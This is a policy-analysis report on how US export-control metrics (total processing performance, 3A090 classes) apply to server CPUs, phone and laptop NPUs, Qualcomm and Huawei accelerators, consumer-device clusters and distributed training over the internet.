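Multiplying the result, in trillions, by the bit length gives total processing performance (TPP), the score BIS uses. The calculation assumes adequate cooling and a constant supply of data from registers. Real programs almost never achieve that, but BIS also asks for the theoretical maximum.

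The Xeon 6980P shows how much depends on the clock rate. Intel's product page gives its base clock as 2.0 GHz. Supermicro, which builds servers with the chip, lists the same base clock, 128 cores, an "all-core turbo" of 3.2 GHz and a maximum of 3.9 GHz that only some of the cores can reach at once. At 2,048 8-bit operations per core per cycle, the base clock gives:

2,048 × 128 × 2.0 billion = 524 trillion operations per second
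524 × 8 = a TPP of about 4,194

The legal class also depends on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of advanced logic silicon. CPU Wiki's *Xeon 6979P* lists three 598 mm² dies, or 1,794 mm² in total, for a 120-core chip. The table assumes the same area for the 6980P, which is in the same series.

| Clock rate | TPP | Performance density | Class for a data center chip | Route to China |
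|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 GHz (base) | 4,194 | 2.3 | 3A090.b | Notice under NAC |
| 3.2 GHz (all-core turbo) | 6,711 | 3.7 | 3A090.a | Full license |
| 3.9 GHz (maximum turbo) | 8,179 | 4.6 | 3A090.a | Full license |

The 6980P moves from the lighter class to the stricter one at about 2.29 GHz. CSET used the all-core turbo where it could find one and the base clock elsewhere, so its method would put the chip in the stricter class. BIS's instruction to use the "maximum value theoretically possible" also suggests using a turbo clock. But Xeons commonly slow down when all their cores do heavy matrix work, so the chip may never run AMX at 3.2 GHz on every core. CSET asked BIS to say which clock companies should use.

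The area is less certain than the clock rates because the CPU Wiki figure appears to leave out the input/output dies. BIS told companies in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) to count every logic die with non-planar transistors, which would probably include the input/output dies. At the base clock, these dies would need to add more than 800 mm² to bring the density below 1.6 and take the chip out of both classes. That is more than the area of one of the chip's large computing dies.

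### How Intel and BIS have treated newer CPUs

Intel's public classification of the 6980P doesn't match any row of the table. Its product page lists the chip under 5A992.c, an entry for mass-market products with encryption, rather than 5A992.z, the version BIS created for such products that also meet the 3A090 thresholds. Intel evidently considers the 6980P to be outside 3A090.

Intel gives no reasons for its listing. It may use a lower clock rate for matrix work and a larger die area than the table does, or it may read the rule as leaving out CPUs. The second reading has some support in the 3A090 text in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which refers to chips "excluded" under the note that lists GPUs and other accelerators, although that note contains no exclusions. CPUs are exempt if the note's list is complete,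 but not if it is only a set of examples, as the word "include" normally implies. The listing is Intel's own, not a BIS ruling.

Intel also publishes export figures for its processors. The page introducing them, last reviewed by the company in September 2026, explains only two older measures, one of them the 64-bit score that replaced MTOPS in 2006. To check a Xeon's TPP, a customer would have to calculate it using CSET's method.

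BIS has left the question open in its main publications on the subject. The list of examples in its February 2025 text still omits CPUs. In June 2026, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* confirmed that "advanced computing items" include products in the .z entries, but did not address whether a CPU can bring a product into one.

BIS did fix a related problem that CSET had identified. Under the 2023 rule, a chip factory had to investigate an order if the finished product would contain both HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. Few CPUs use HBM, so a Chinese company could have ordered a powerful CPU without triggering an investigation. The January 2025 presumption that advanced logic chips are controlled closed this gap because it applies with or without HBM. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association's comments (SIA 2025),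 BIS had found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also reach the thresholds. The presumption binds only the companies that make and package chips, so it doesn't affect how Intel classifies a finished Xeon for sale.

### What controls on CPUs would cost

CSET expected controls on CPUs to hurt American sellers. China provided 27% of Intel's revenue across all products in 2023. CSET thought even narrow restrictions would make Chinese customers fear losing access to more American processors, and that some would switch early to domestic designers such as Loongson, T-Head and HiSilicon. The extra sales would help those firms develop better CPUs. SIA (2024) similarly argued that broad controls on less advanced chips in general enlarge the market for Chinese suppliers and so justify more investment in them. SIA represents the companies that would lose the sales, but its argument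 fits the CPU market well because Chinese firms already sell working alternatives.

Even the lighter NAC route would be awkward for CPUs. BIS allows only one end user on each notice and does not accept a distributor as a party, according to its 2023 answers. Companies often sell server CPUs through distributors and server makers, who may not know the final customer when they place an order.

Exempting CPUs would also have drawbacks. CSET pointed out that Chinese companies could use the exempt chips for inference and save their scarce AI accelerators for training. The DeepSeek-R1 results suggest that this would help when serving a few users at a time, but in a busy service one Xeon replaces only a small fraction of an H100. The case for treating CPUs strictly has also weakened since January 2026, when BIS began to consider licenses for Nvidia's H200. That GPU has more than twice the TPP of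 the 6980P at all-core turbo and over five times its memory bandwidth.

CSET predicted that Intel and AMD would respond to enforcement by disabling the matrix or vector instructions in chips for China. Intel had disabled a vector extension in its 2021 Alder Lake processors, first in software and later permanently in hardware. Without AMX, the 6980P would have to use AVX-512, which does about an eighth as much arithmetic per cycle. Its TPP at 3.2 GHz would drop from 6,711 to about 840, far below every threshold in 3A090.

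With AMX disabled, however, the chip would keep its memory bandwidth of 845 GB per second, which would let it generate at most about 46 tokens per second with DeepSeek-R1 at 4 bits. That rate requires only about 3.4 trillion operations per second, and AVX-512 peaks at about 105 trillion 8-bit operations per second on this chip. Losing AMX would therefore slow the processing of long prompts and the serving of many users, but a single user would notice little difference in generation speed.

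## Phone and laptop processors scaled up for AI

Current phones can run small language models without an internet connection, and they do much of this work on the neural processing unit (NPU) in their main chip. Several companies have scaled up phone processor designs into data center accelerators. Others have linked phones and small computers together without changing the chips, which requires only products that anyone may buy.

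### How an NPU works

Huawei's Mate 10, released in 2017, was the first phone with an NPU, according to Android Authority's *It's been 8 years of phone AI chips*. A phone chip runs on only a few watts and has no fan, so energy per operation matters more than top speed. Most of that energy goes into moving numbers. Mark Horowitz, a chip designer at Stanford, estimated in 2014 that multiplying two 8-bit numbers took about 0.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while one read from main memory took more than 1,000.

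An NPU saves energy by using each number many times after fetching it. Before the model runs, software divides every layer into blocks that fit in a small memory inside the NPU. The NPU copies in a block of weights, passes the inputs through a grid of multiply-and-add circuits, and keeps the running totals next to the grid until the block is finished. One instruction starts thousands of multiplications, so the chip spends little energy on reading instructions. The circuits mostly handle short numbers, which have 8 or 4 bits and sometimes only 2.

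This specialization makes NPUs hard to use for tasks their makers did not plan for. Nvidia's CUDA software lets programmers control a GPU in detail, but phone makers mostly offer ready-made functions that differ from brand to brand. Android Authority reports that Samsung withdrew its NPU programming kit and that Google retired its common Android interface. Google's replacement, LiteRT, can run the same model on CPUs, GPUs and the NPUs of two chipmakers, Qualcomm and MediaTek. Developers must set the model's precision in advance, which suits a finished model but not one in training. Training also needs higher-precision numbers than most NPUs handle well.

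### Scoring phone and laptop chips

Total processing performance (TPP), the main score in the US rules, depends on a chip's peak rate, which phone chipmakers often omit from their specifications. Apple gave a rate for the A17 Pro, its top phone chip of 2023. Qualcomm gives one for the NPU in the Snapdragon X2 Elite, a laptop chip announced in 2025, and AMD gives a combined figure for the CPU, GPU and NPU in its Ryzen AI Max+ 395 laptop chip. The table assumes that all three rates are for 8-bit numbers, as is conventional.

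| Chip | Rate (trillion operations/s) | TPP | Chips equal to one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A17 Pro, NPU only | 35 | 280 | 57 |
| Snapdragon X2 Elite, NPU only | 80 | 640 | 25 |
| Ryzen AI Max+ 395, whole chip | 126 | 1,008 | 16 |

The first two scores are lower than the ones the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would use to classify the chips, because BIS counts every processing unit on a chip. The phone chip is also three years old. Today's leading phone chips include Apple's A20 Pro and Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Extreme Gen 6, according to ETV Bharat's *Qualcomm To Unveil New AI Coprocessor Chip At MWC 2027* (2026). If one of them reached 100 trillion operations per second, its TPP would be 800, and 20 such chips would match the TPP of an H100. All these scores are below 1,600, where the controls on data center chips begin, and far below the 4,800 limit for consumer chips.

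The ratios for memory bandwidth are similar. An H100 reads memory about 66 times as fast as a phone with 51 GB/s, and about 13 times as fast as the AMD chip, which reaches 256 GB/s. So the 57 phones that match an H100 in arithmetic would, on paper, also roughly match its memory bandwidth. But the H100 can apply all of its arithmetic to one set of weights in one memory, while the phones would have to divide the model and exchange results over much slower links.

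### Qualcomm's path from Hexagon to server racks

Qualcomm, an American company, supplies the main processors for many Android phones. Its NPU, Hexagon, began as a signal processor for jobs such as decoding sound, and Qualcomm later added vector and matrix units. In 2019 Qualcomm announced the Cloud AI 100, a server chip with up to 16 cores that combine the same kinds of units. The fastest version performed 400 trillion 8-bit operations per second on a 75-watt card. Qualcomm rated all the AI hardware in the Snapdragon 865, its top phone chip at the time, at 15 trillion operations per second.

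The enlarged chip has a TPP of 3,200, compared with 120 for the phone chip. That puts it at least in 3A090.b, the less strict class, because no single die is large enough to bring its performance density below the limit. Each core Qualcomm includes adds about 200 to the TPP, so a version with seven cores would score 1,400 and fall outside 3A090.

Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, said at the company's investor day in June 2026 that it had used the Cloud AI 100 to learn how to mature its software. Qualcomm can now get new models running on its accelerator within 24 hours, according to the event transcript (Qualcomm, 2026). The company announced two successors, the AI200 and AI250, in October 2025. In June 2026 it grouped them with a later accelerator, the AI300, and a server CPU in a new line called Dragonfly.

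The figures for the Dragonfly cards below come from Qualcomm's (2026) announcement and its earlier product descriptions. Qualcomm gives the bandwidth of the AI200 and AI300 only as multiples, so the table's bandwidth figures for these two cards are calculated from those multiples.

| Accelerator | Memory per card | Memory bandwidth per card | Power | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud AI 100 | Up to 32 GB | 0.14 TB/s | 75 W per card | Since 2021 |
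| Cloud AI 100 Ultra | 128 GB | 0.55 TB/s | 150 W per card | Announced in 2023 |
| AI200 | 768 GB | About 7.4 TB/s | 160 kW per rack | Planned for 2026 |
| AI250 | — | 133 TB/s | 160 kW per rack | Samples in mid-2027 |
| AI300 | — | About 400 TB/s | — | Samples in 2028 |

The AI200 uses LPDDR5X, a type of phone memory, instead of the HBM in Nvidia's data center GPUs. LPDDR costs less per gigabyte, so Qualcomm could give each card 768 GB, more than two and a half times as much as Nvidia's Rubin has. But LPDDR is also slower. An AI200 card takes about 100 milliseconds to read its entire memory, while Rubin takes about 15.

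The AI250 has a different memory design, called High Bandwidth Compute (HBC), which puts the AI processor directly under a stack of memory so that data travels a short distance vertically instead of across the package. Amon said in December 2026 that working silicon used 0.33 picojoules per bit moved, better than the target of 0.5, according to MarketBeat's *Qualcomm Holds 2027 Forecast as Data Center Demand Outpaces Supply*. At that rate, moving 133 terabytes per second would take about 350 watts. That bandwidth is a design target for what Qualcomm calls "effective" bandwidth, so it may not be directly comparable with Rubin's 19.2 terabytes per second.

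Qualcomm's C1000 server CPU, which Meta plans to use, has more than 250 cores and is due in 2028. Its Oryon cores go back to Nuvia, a startup that set out to build server CPUs before Qualcomm bought it in 2021. Qualcomm first used them in laptops, phones and cars. Tony Pialis, who runs Qualcomm's data center business, told investors that the server version was based on mobile computing but "built from the ground up."

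Humain, a Saudi AI company, was the first announced customer for the AI200. It planned to install 200 megawatts of Qualcomm's systems from 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Qualcomm Soars After Taking Aim at Nvidia With New AI Chips* (2025). That would be 1,250 racks at 160 kilowatts each. By June 2026 Humain had received the older AI100 systems.

Most of Qualcomm's early data center revenue will come from products other than the accelerators that descend from Hexagon. The company forecasts $5 billion for the fiscal year that began in autumn 2026, and Amon said Amazon accounts for most of it. Qualcomm's agreement with Amazon covers custom chips and optical links, according to Qualcomm (2026). Qualcomm got much of its technology for such links by buying Alphawave, which specialized in them. The Hexagon-derived accelerators will start to add significant revenue only in 2027, according to CNA's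 *Qualcomm shares slide as smartphone weakness clouds growth push*.

### Versions for China

China provided 46% of Qualcomm's revenue in 2025, almost all of it from phone chips. During Qualcomm's investor day, CEO Cristiano Amon told Nikkei Asia that the company would bring all four of its data center product lines (accelerators, CPUs, custom chips and connectivity) to China. Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm plans China-specific data center chips* quotes him as saying, "We have versions of all of our products that comply with those guidelines." Qualcomm's announcement of the Dragonfly line the same day lists no separate models for China and gives no total processing performance (TPP) for any chip, so outsiders can't tell how much slower the Chinese versions would be.

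Chips with a low TPP could still be very good at generating text, because TPP does not count memory bandwidth. Suppose Qualcomm cut an AI250 card to a single chip with a TPP just under 1,600 but kept all of the card's bandwidth. The chip could still perform almost 200 trillion 8-bit operations per second, enough for about 3,100 tokens per second with a 32-billion-parameter model, and its memory bandwidth would allow about 4,200. Rubin's memory bandwidth limits it to 600 tokens per second for one user of the same model at 8 bits. Real speeds would be much lower, and BIS could intervene because of the chip's bandwidth, as it did with Nvidia's H20.

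Nvidia's experience suggests that a compliant chip may not sell well either. Tom's Hardware reports that H20 sales had fallen to about $50 million by late 2025, and that Beijing has pressed data center operators to buy at least half their chips from domestic suppliers. The government steers Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent toward the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon.

In late May 2026 Bloomberg reported that Qualcomm had a deal with ByteDance, TikTok's owner, for custom AI chips designed to meet the US thresholds, according to TrendForce. Qualcomm would turn a design that ByteDance had already completed into a production-ready chip, according to Newswav's *Qualcomm strikes AI chip deal with TikTok owner ByteDance*. A month later, Constantin (2026), in *Qualcomm in talks to design custom chips for ByteDance*, still described the two as negotiating. ByteDance is also developing a server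 CPU with Qualcomm's help and wants it ready in early 2027. The partnership should help ByteDance secure factory capacity, according to Chen (2026), in *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU*.

In December, Amon listed a large Chinese cloud company among Qualcomm's customers, without naming it. An analyst asked whether restrictions could affect those sales. Amon replied that the forecast had not changed and that Qualcomm had always followed the rules, but did not directly say whether the customer's chips were below the computing threshold.

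BIS's November rule may complicate such projects. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it leaves chip factories fewer ways to overcome the presumption that certain advanced chips belong in 3A090.a, and some of the remaining ways depend on where the designer or its parent is headquartered. Holland & Knight adds that companies based outside certain listed countries and Taiwan can't become authorized designers. The legal status of a ByteDance chip may therefore depend on whether BIS considers ByteDance or Qualcomm its designer.

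### Huawei's Da Vinci cores

Huawei planned its phone and server chips together. It introduced a core design called Da Vinci in 2018 and made it in several sizes. The Ascend 910, a data center chip released in 2019, has 32 of the largest cores. Each core can do 4,096 multiply-and-add steps on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle, and together they reach about 256 trillion operations per second at 310 watts. The Kirin 990 5G, a phone chip from the same year, has two smaller Da Vinci cores and a tiny one that handles light tasks while the phone is mostly idle.

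The core sizes share a basic structure, with a matrix unit, a vector unit and a scalar unit fed from memory inside the core. Huawei's engineers could therefore reuse much of the software that translates models into instructions. The server chip still needed parts that no phone has, including HBM and links to other Ascend chips.

Cambricon also moved from phones to data centers. Before Huawei had its own NPU design, it licensed Cambricon's for the Mate 10's processor. Cambricon now sells data center accelerators that compete with Huawei's.

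Huawei lost its manufacturer because of US restrictions but kept its chip designs. In 2020 the United States barred TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made both the Kirin and the Ascend chips, from supplying Huawei. Huawei later had newer chips in both families made in China. In 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights found a die made by TSMC in one of Huawei's newer Ascend accelerators, which suggested someone had ordered it on Huawei's behalf. BIS introduced the presumption for chip factories a few months later.

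### Clusters of desktop computers

A buyer that has no chip design of its own can use finished computers. Apple's Mac Studio is a popular choice because its processor and graphics cores share one large memory. The top model's M3 Ultra chip is made of two joined M3 Max laptop chips and has up to 512 GB of memory, with a memory bandwidth of 819 GB/s. Four of these computers have almost the same total bandwidth as one H100 and many times its memory.

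In December 2025, the hardware reviewer Jeff Geerling tested four Mac Studios on loan from Apple. Together they had 1.5 terabytes of memory and cost about $40,000. Geerling ran a version of Qwen3 that has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion of them for each token. He ran it with Exo, a program that divides a model among several computers, which used a new feature that lets one Mac read another's memory directly.

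| Mac Studios | Exo, with direct memory access | llama.cpp, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 tokens/s | 20 tokens/s |
| 2 | 26 tokens/s | 17 tokens/s |
| 4 | 32 tokens/s | 15 tokens/s |

Four machines were only 1.6 times as fast as one, and with llama.cpp each extra machine slowed the model down. The main benefit of the cluster was that it could run models too large for any one of the Macs. One was Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, which ran at about 28 tokens per second. That is fast enough for one person, but Geerling's test does not show how the cluster would perform with hundreds of users.

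Nvidia launched a small AI computer, the DGX Spark, in October 2025 at $3,999. Its chip combines CPU cores with a Blackwell GPU and 128 GB of LPDDR5X memory, an arrangement typical of laptops. LMSYS, a group that develops software for running language models, tested it with a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. The Spark generated about 50 tokens per second, while an RTX 5090 gaming card reached 205. The card has almost seven times the Spark's memory bandwidth but a quarter of its memory.

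Nvidia advertises 1,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for the Spark, but that speed requires half the weights to be zero, so the Spark's TPP is about 2,000. A data center chip with that score would fall under 3A090 unless it was unusually large. The Spark's classification may therefore depend on how Nvidia markets it. Nvidia presents it as a desktop computer but gives it the same DGX name as its data center systems.

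Combining different small computers can offset the weaknesses of each. EXO Labs connected two DGX Sparks to a Mac Studio and gave an 8-billion-parameter model a prompt of about 8,000 tokens. The Sparks processed the prompt in 1.5 seconds, compared with 5.6 seconds on the Mac. The Mac then generated 32 tokens in 0.9 seconds, compared with 2.9 seconds on the Sparks. Together they finished in 2.3 seconds, 2.8 times as fast as the Mac alone. EXO Labs was testing its own software, Exo, and a longer answer would have reduced the advantage over the Mac.

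Geerling also built a cluster from four Framework computers, each with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 laptop chip and 128 GB of memory. The cluster could hold Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, but ran it at only about 0.7 tokens per second, too slow for a conversation. Each computer held part of the model and they worked one after another, so the cluster could not read weights faster than a single computer.

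### Servers made of phones

Old phones are even cheaper. *Junkyard Computing* (2023), by Switzer and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, describes a small server made of ten used Pixel 3A phones. The server ran ordinary web services, and the researchers mainly wanted to reduce carbon emissions by keeping old hardware in use. In 2025 a team at the University of Tartu in Estonia built tiny data centers from discarded phones for about 8 euros each, and used one underwater to help count sea life. Neither project ran large language models.

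*More is Different* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Chinese researchers, describes a commercial server that holds 60 new Snapdragon 865 phone chips in a case about 9 centimeters high. Companies had already installed many of these servers, mostly to run mobile games for remote players. At a TPP of 120 per chip, the server totals 7,200, or 45% of an H100's score, but it falls outside the controls because BIS scores each chip separately. The researchers found that the phone chips used less energy than conventional servers for some video and AI jobs, but not all.

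*SoCFlow* (2024) used such servers to train neural networks at night, when few people were playing games. Slow connections between the chips were the main obstacle, so the program divided the chips into groups that exchanged results less often. It also ran part of the training in low precision on the NPU and the rest on the CPU. With the same power budget, it trained about as fast as an Nvidia V100, a data center GPU from 2017, and used 2.3 to 10.2 times less energy. The networks were small enough to fit in the memory of a single phone, and most were for recognizing images. A large language model would have to be spread across many chips, which would need to exchange far more data.

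### Controlling a product when its design is shared

Qualcomm and Huawei both reused core designs, software tools and engineers. According to MarketBeat (2026), Amon has described Qualcomm's approach as configuring the same blocks of chip design for different products. To turn these blocks into a server product, a company must still add more cores, a larger memory system, links between chips, error correction, and cooling that lets the chip run at full power all day. The gap between the Cloud AI 100 and the Dragonfly line suggests that these additions take years.

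A rule that classifies finished products works reasonably well against a buyer that has no chip design, because owning a million phones does not give a company the files it would need to build a larger NPU. When Qualcomm builds a larger NPU, BIS can control that chip without controlling the phones. The controls also cover technology associated with chips in 3A090, but they probably don't cover a core design from an ordinary phone chip just because an engineer could put 32 copies of the core on a larger die.

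The rule has less effect on a company such as Huawei, which owns its designs and doesn't need an export license to enlarge them. The United States can limit such a company mainly by restricting the factories and equipment that make advanced chips. ByteDance is in between because it has its own chip design but wants an American company's help to get it manufactured.

Data center designs are also starting to move back into phones. Qualcomm plans to show a small HBC chip for phones and tablets at a trade fair in Barcelona in March 2027. Amon said several large AI companies want phones to run models with 100 billion parameters by 2028, according to ETV Bharat; the current Hexagon handles up to 30 billion. At 4 bits per parameter, the larger model would need about 50 GB, more memory than any current phone has. If Qualcomm succeeds, ordinary phones will have much faster memory for AI, while the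 TPP of their chips may hardly change.

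## Linking many small processors for training and inference

A buyer who can get only small processors can try to compensate by using more of them. By rated speed, 1,000 RTX 5090 gaming cards do as much training arithmetic as about 210 H100s. But to train one model together, the cards must divide the work and keep exchanging results, which is hard because they have slow links and little memory. Inference is easier to divide because different users' requests don't depend on one another.

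### Splitting the work by data, by layer and within a layer

The simplest way to divide training among chips is data parallelism, in which every chip holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the training text. Before each update, the chips average their gradients so that all the copies stay the same. The amount of data they exchange at each update depends on the size of the model, not on how much text each chip has processed.

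Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layer. Each chip holds a few consecutive layers, sends its outputs to the next chip, and later receives gradients back from it. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, calculated this traffic for a model whose layers output 5,120 numbers per token. For a 4,096-token text, at 32 bits per number, 671 megabits must cross each boundary between chips, which takes more than three seconds over a 200-megabit-per-second internet connection.

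Tensor parallelism divides the weight matrices themselves, so that all the chips work on every layer at once. They then have to combine their partial results, usually twice per layer on the way forward and twice on the way back. A 32-layer model needs 128 such exchanges for each batch of text, while a pipeline of four chips needs six. (Mixture-of-experts models allow a further division, with different experts on different chips.)

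Engineers usually combine these methods and give the fastest links to the method that communicates most. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 H100s, using tensor parallelism inside each server, where NVLink connects the chips. According to Avraham and colleagues, DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism when training its V3 model partly because its H800s had slower links. Luo and colleagues also avoided it on their RTX 5090s, using only data and pipeline parallelism.

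Processors with less memory force a buyer to split a model across more of them. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a model with 2 billion parameters fills a 32 GB gaming card before it stores any intermediate results. Luo and colleagues therefore spread each copy of their model over two cards at first and four later. Training a model with 70 billion parameters needs 1,120 GB on the same basis. One server with eight B200s has 1,536 GB, so all the traffic between layers can stay on NVLink. The same model would need at least 35 gaming cards in five servers, and some of that traffic would have to cross the slower network between servers.

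### Averaging the gradients of a 7-billion-parameter model

The gradients of a model with 7 billion parameters take up 14 GB at 16 bits each. In the usual method of averaging, called a ring all-reduce, the chips pass slices of the gradients around a ring, first to add them up and then to hand out the totals. With N chips, each one sends:

2 × (N − 1) ÷ N × 14 GB ≈ 28 GB

For comparison, suppose 256 H200s train the model on 4 million tokens per step. Each step requires 6 × 7 billion × 4 million operations, which takes about 1.6 seconds if each chip sustains 400 trillion operations per second. The last column of the table assumes the chips stop computing while they exchange gradients.

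| Link | Speed in one direction | Time to average | Time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink on an H100 or H200 | 450 GB/s | 0.06 s | 96% |
| Data center network, 200 gigabits/s per chip | 25 GB/s | 1.1 s | 59% |
| Internet, 1 gigabit/s | 0.125 GB/s | 224 s | 0.7% |
| Internet, averaging every 500 steps | 0.125 GB/s | 0.45 s per step | 79% |

Programs usually do much of the averaging while the chips are still computing, so a data center network adds less time in practice than the table implies. But when communication takes 224 seconds and arithmetic takes 1.6 seconds, overlapping them saves at most 1.6 seconds.

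Gaming cards in one building are much closer to the second row than to the third. With a good network and modified drivers, 24 of Luo and colleagues' cards in three servers averaged data at about 20 GB/s. At that rate, averaging would take 1.4 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter model. With Nvidia's software as shipped, which restricts transfers between servers, the rate was about 9 GB/s.

### Sending less data, less often

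Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the best-known method of averaging less often, DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), in 2023. Several groups of chips start from the same weights, and each trains alone for a set number of steps. Every group then subtracts its new weights from the old ones, and the groups average these differences and apply the result as a single update:

Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ
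θ′ = θ − α × average of all Δᵣ

Here θ is the shared set of weights at the start of the round, θᵣ is group r's weights at the end, θ′ is the new shared set, and α sets the size of the update. The groups' weights diverge while they train separately, so the result differs from that of ordinary training and can be worse.

How much quality is lost depends on the setup. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, reports that DiLoCo's inventors trained for 500 steps between averages with only a small loss of quality. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) found a larger loss when eight workers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters over links of 100 megabits per second.

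| Steps between averages | Time spent computing | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 18.65 |
| 500 | 74% | 22.67 |
| 1,000 | 85% | 28.17 |

These runs were short, at 10 billion tokens, so workers with long gaps between averaging steps had few chances to synchronize. Adding groups also lowers model quality. Epoch AI estimates that going from one group to eight has the same effect as a 1.5-fold cut in computing power. If the trend continued, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computing power as a single cluster to train an equally good model.

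A second saving comes from compressing the updates. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers in an update. Each number sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, so a block took 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. The software added whatever it had not sent to the next update, so that small but persistent changes were eventually sent.

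Compression shrank each update of the 72-billion-parameter model from 288 GB to about 2 GB. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were computing 94.5% of the time. The paper gives the connection limits as 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. But each participant had to download up to 19 updates, which would take about ten minutes at that speed. The limits were probably in megabytes per second, which would mean connections much faster than most homes have.

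Both savings apply to data parallelism, in which every participant needs enough memory for a full copy of the model. To use small cards on a large model, developers have to compress the traffic between layers instead. Pluralis Research, the company behind *Agora*, designed its models so that a layer's output, normally 5,120 numbers, can be sent as about 51. The receiving chip can reconstruct the full output exactly because every layer's output is confined to the same few directions. Snewin reports in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that, for a model with 7.5 billion parameters, sending one text's outputs to the next stage at 100 megabits per second takes 0.05 seconds instead of 5.

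### The largest runs over the internet

The table lists the main runs with known hardware. The last column gives each run's training arithmetic, estimated with the usual formula of 6 × parameters × tokens, except for Pluralis-8B, whose developers measured it.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Chips | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10²² |
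| Node0-7.5B (2025) | 7.5 billion | 36 billion | Over 1,700 consumer GPUs in the course of the run | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | About 135 B200s on average | 5 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | About 100 at a time, mostly gaming and workstation cards | 3 × 10²² |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 A100s | 7 × 10²⁰ |

Covenant-72B is the largest of these by far, and it used no consumer chips. Each participant needed at least eight B200s, which together rent for about $50 an hour. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B of 2023, which trained on almost twice as many tokens. It did worse than Llama 2 on several tests of common sense. In the AI newsletter *ImportAI 449*, Clark compared it to a standard model of 2023 or 2024. Covenant-72B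 still did much better than earlier models trained over the internet. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% on MMLU, and Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from another internet project, scored 24.2%, about the score expected from guessing.

Pluralis-8B is the best evidence on consumer chips. Anyone with a suitable card and connection could apply to join, and 330 contributed machines took part over 40 days in May and June 2026, with about 60 connected at a time. The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 made up 55% of the contributed machines, and most of the rest were workstation cards or the L40S, a data center card. The run did not depend on volunteers alone, because Pluralis ran the first and last stages of the model on its own machines and kept four more of its machines in each middle stage.

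The system processed 63% as many tokens per unit of rated computing power as a cluster of H100s. That is a good result for machines scattered over the internet, but all the chips together had the rated computing power of only about 40 H100s, so they did the work of about 25. The model's prediction error was slightly higher than that of a reference run in one cluster. The team stopped the reference run after less than half as many steps. Both runs used the same compressed design, so the comparison measures the harm from unreliable machines but not any harm from compression.

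A buyer who owns the cards has little reason to spread them across many sites. Luo and colleagues' cluster of RTX 5090s in Beijing did more than twice as much training arithmetic per card-hour as the Pluralis-8B network, partly because it used 8-bit numbers for much of the work. Training over the internet is more useful to groups that can't afford a cluster, or to anyone who wants to avoid a single large, visible site.

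Orion-100B shows that scattered chips can hold a 100-billion-parameter model. Its developer, Macrocosmos, divided each copy of the model among 16 A100s and ran three copies across five American data centers. Cruz's *Orion-100B* reports that the chips trained about 65% as fast as they would have side by side, and that they were in the training phase 82% of the time. The company stopped after two days to save money. A common rule of thumb recommends 2 trillion tokens for a model of this size, which would have taken seven years at the run's 9,000 tokens per second. 0G, a company that promotes the method used in DiLoCoX, an earlier 107-billion-parameter test, acknowledges that the test was also only a demonstration, with 4,000 steps over a simulated connection.

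In September 2026 Pluralis trained a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, but on only 62.4 billion tokens. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes the training run as a test of new software that lets machines pass results directly to one another.

### Reinforcement learning with scattered workers

After initial training, developers now train many models further with reinforcement learning. The model generates many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and it often takes more than 90% of a run's time, according to Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs*.

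This work is much easier to distribute across many machines. Each worker needs the current weights but sends back only text, which takes up about 40 kilobytes per 10,000 tokens. By contrast, the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model at 16 bits take up 64 GB and need almost nine minutes to download at one gigabit per second. Workers can keep generating text with the old weights during the download, because training still works when the attempts come from a version of the model that is a few steps out of date.

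Prime Intellect used this method in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, on attempts from more than 800 machines. The machines that wrote attempts used about four times as much computing power as those that updated the weights, according to Epoch AI. Pluralis has tried a similar arrangement in which scattered Apple computers wrote the attempts and a data center GPU made the updates. A company with a limited supply of data center GPUs could therefore keep them for the updates and buy consumer hardware to write the attempts.

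### How far internet training can grow

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computing than the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, which finished later, is in the same range. Pluralis-8B, the best run on mostly consumer and workstation cards, used about 15 times less computing than Covenant-72B, and so more than 10,000 times less than the largest models.

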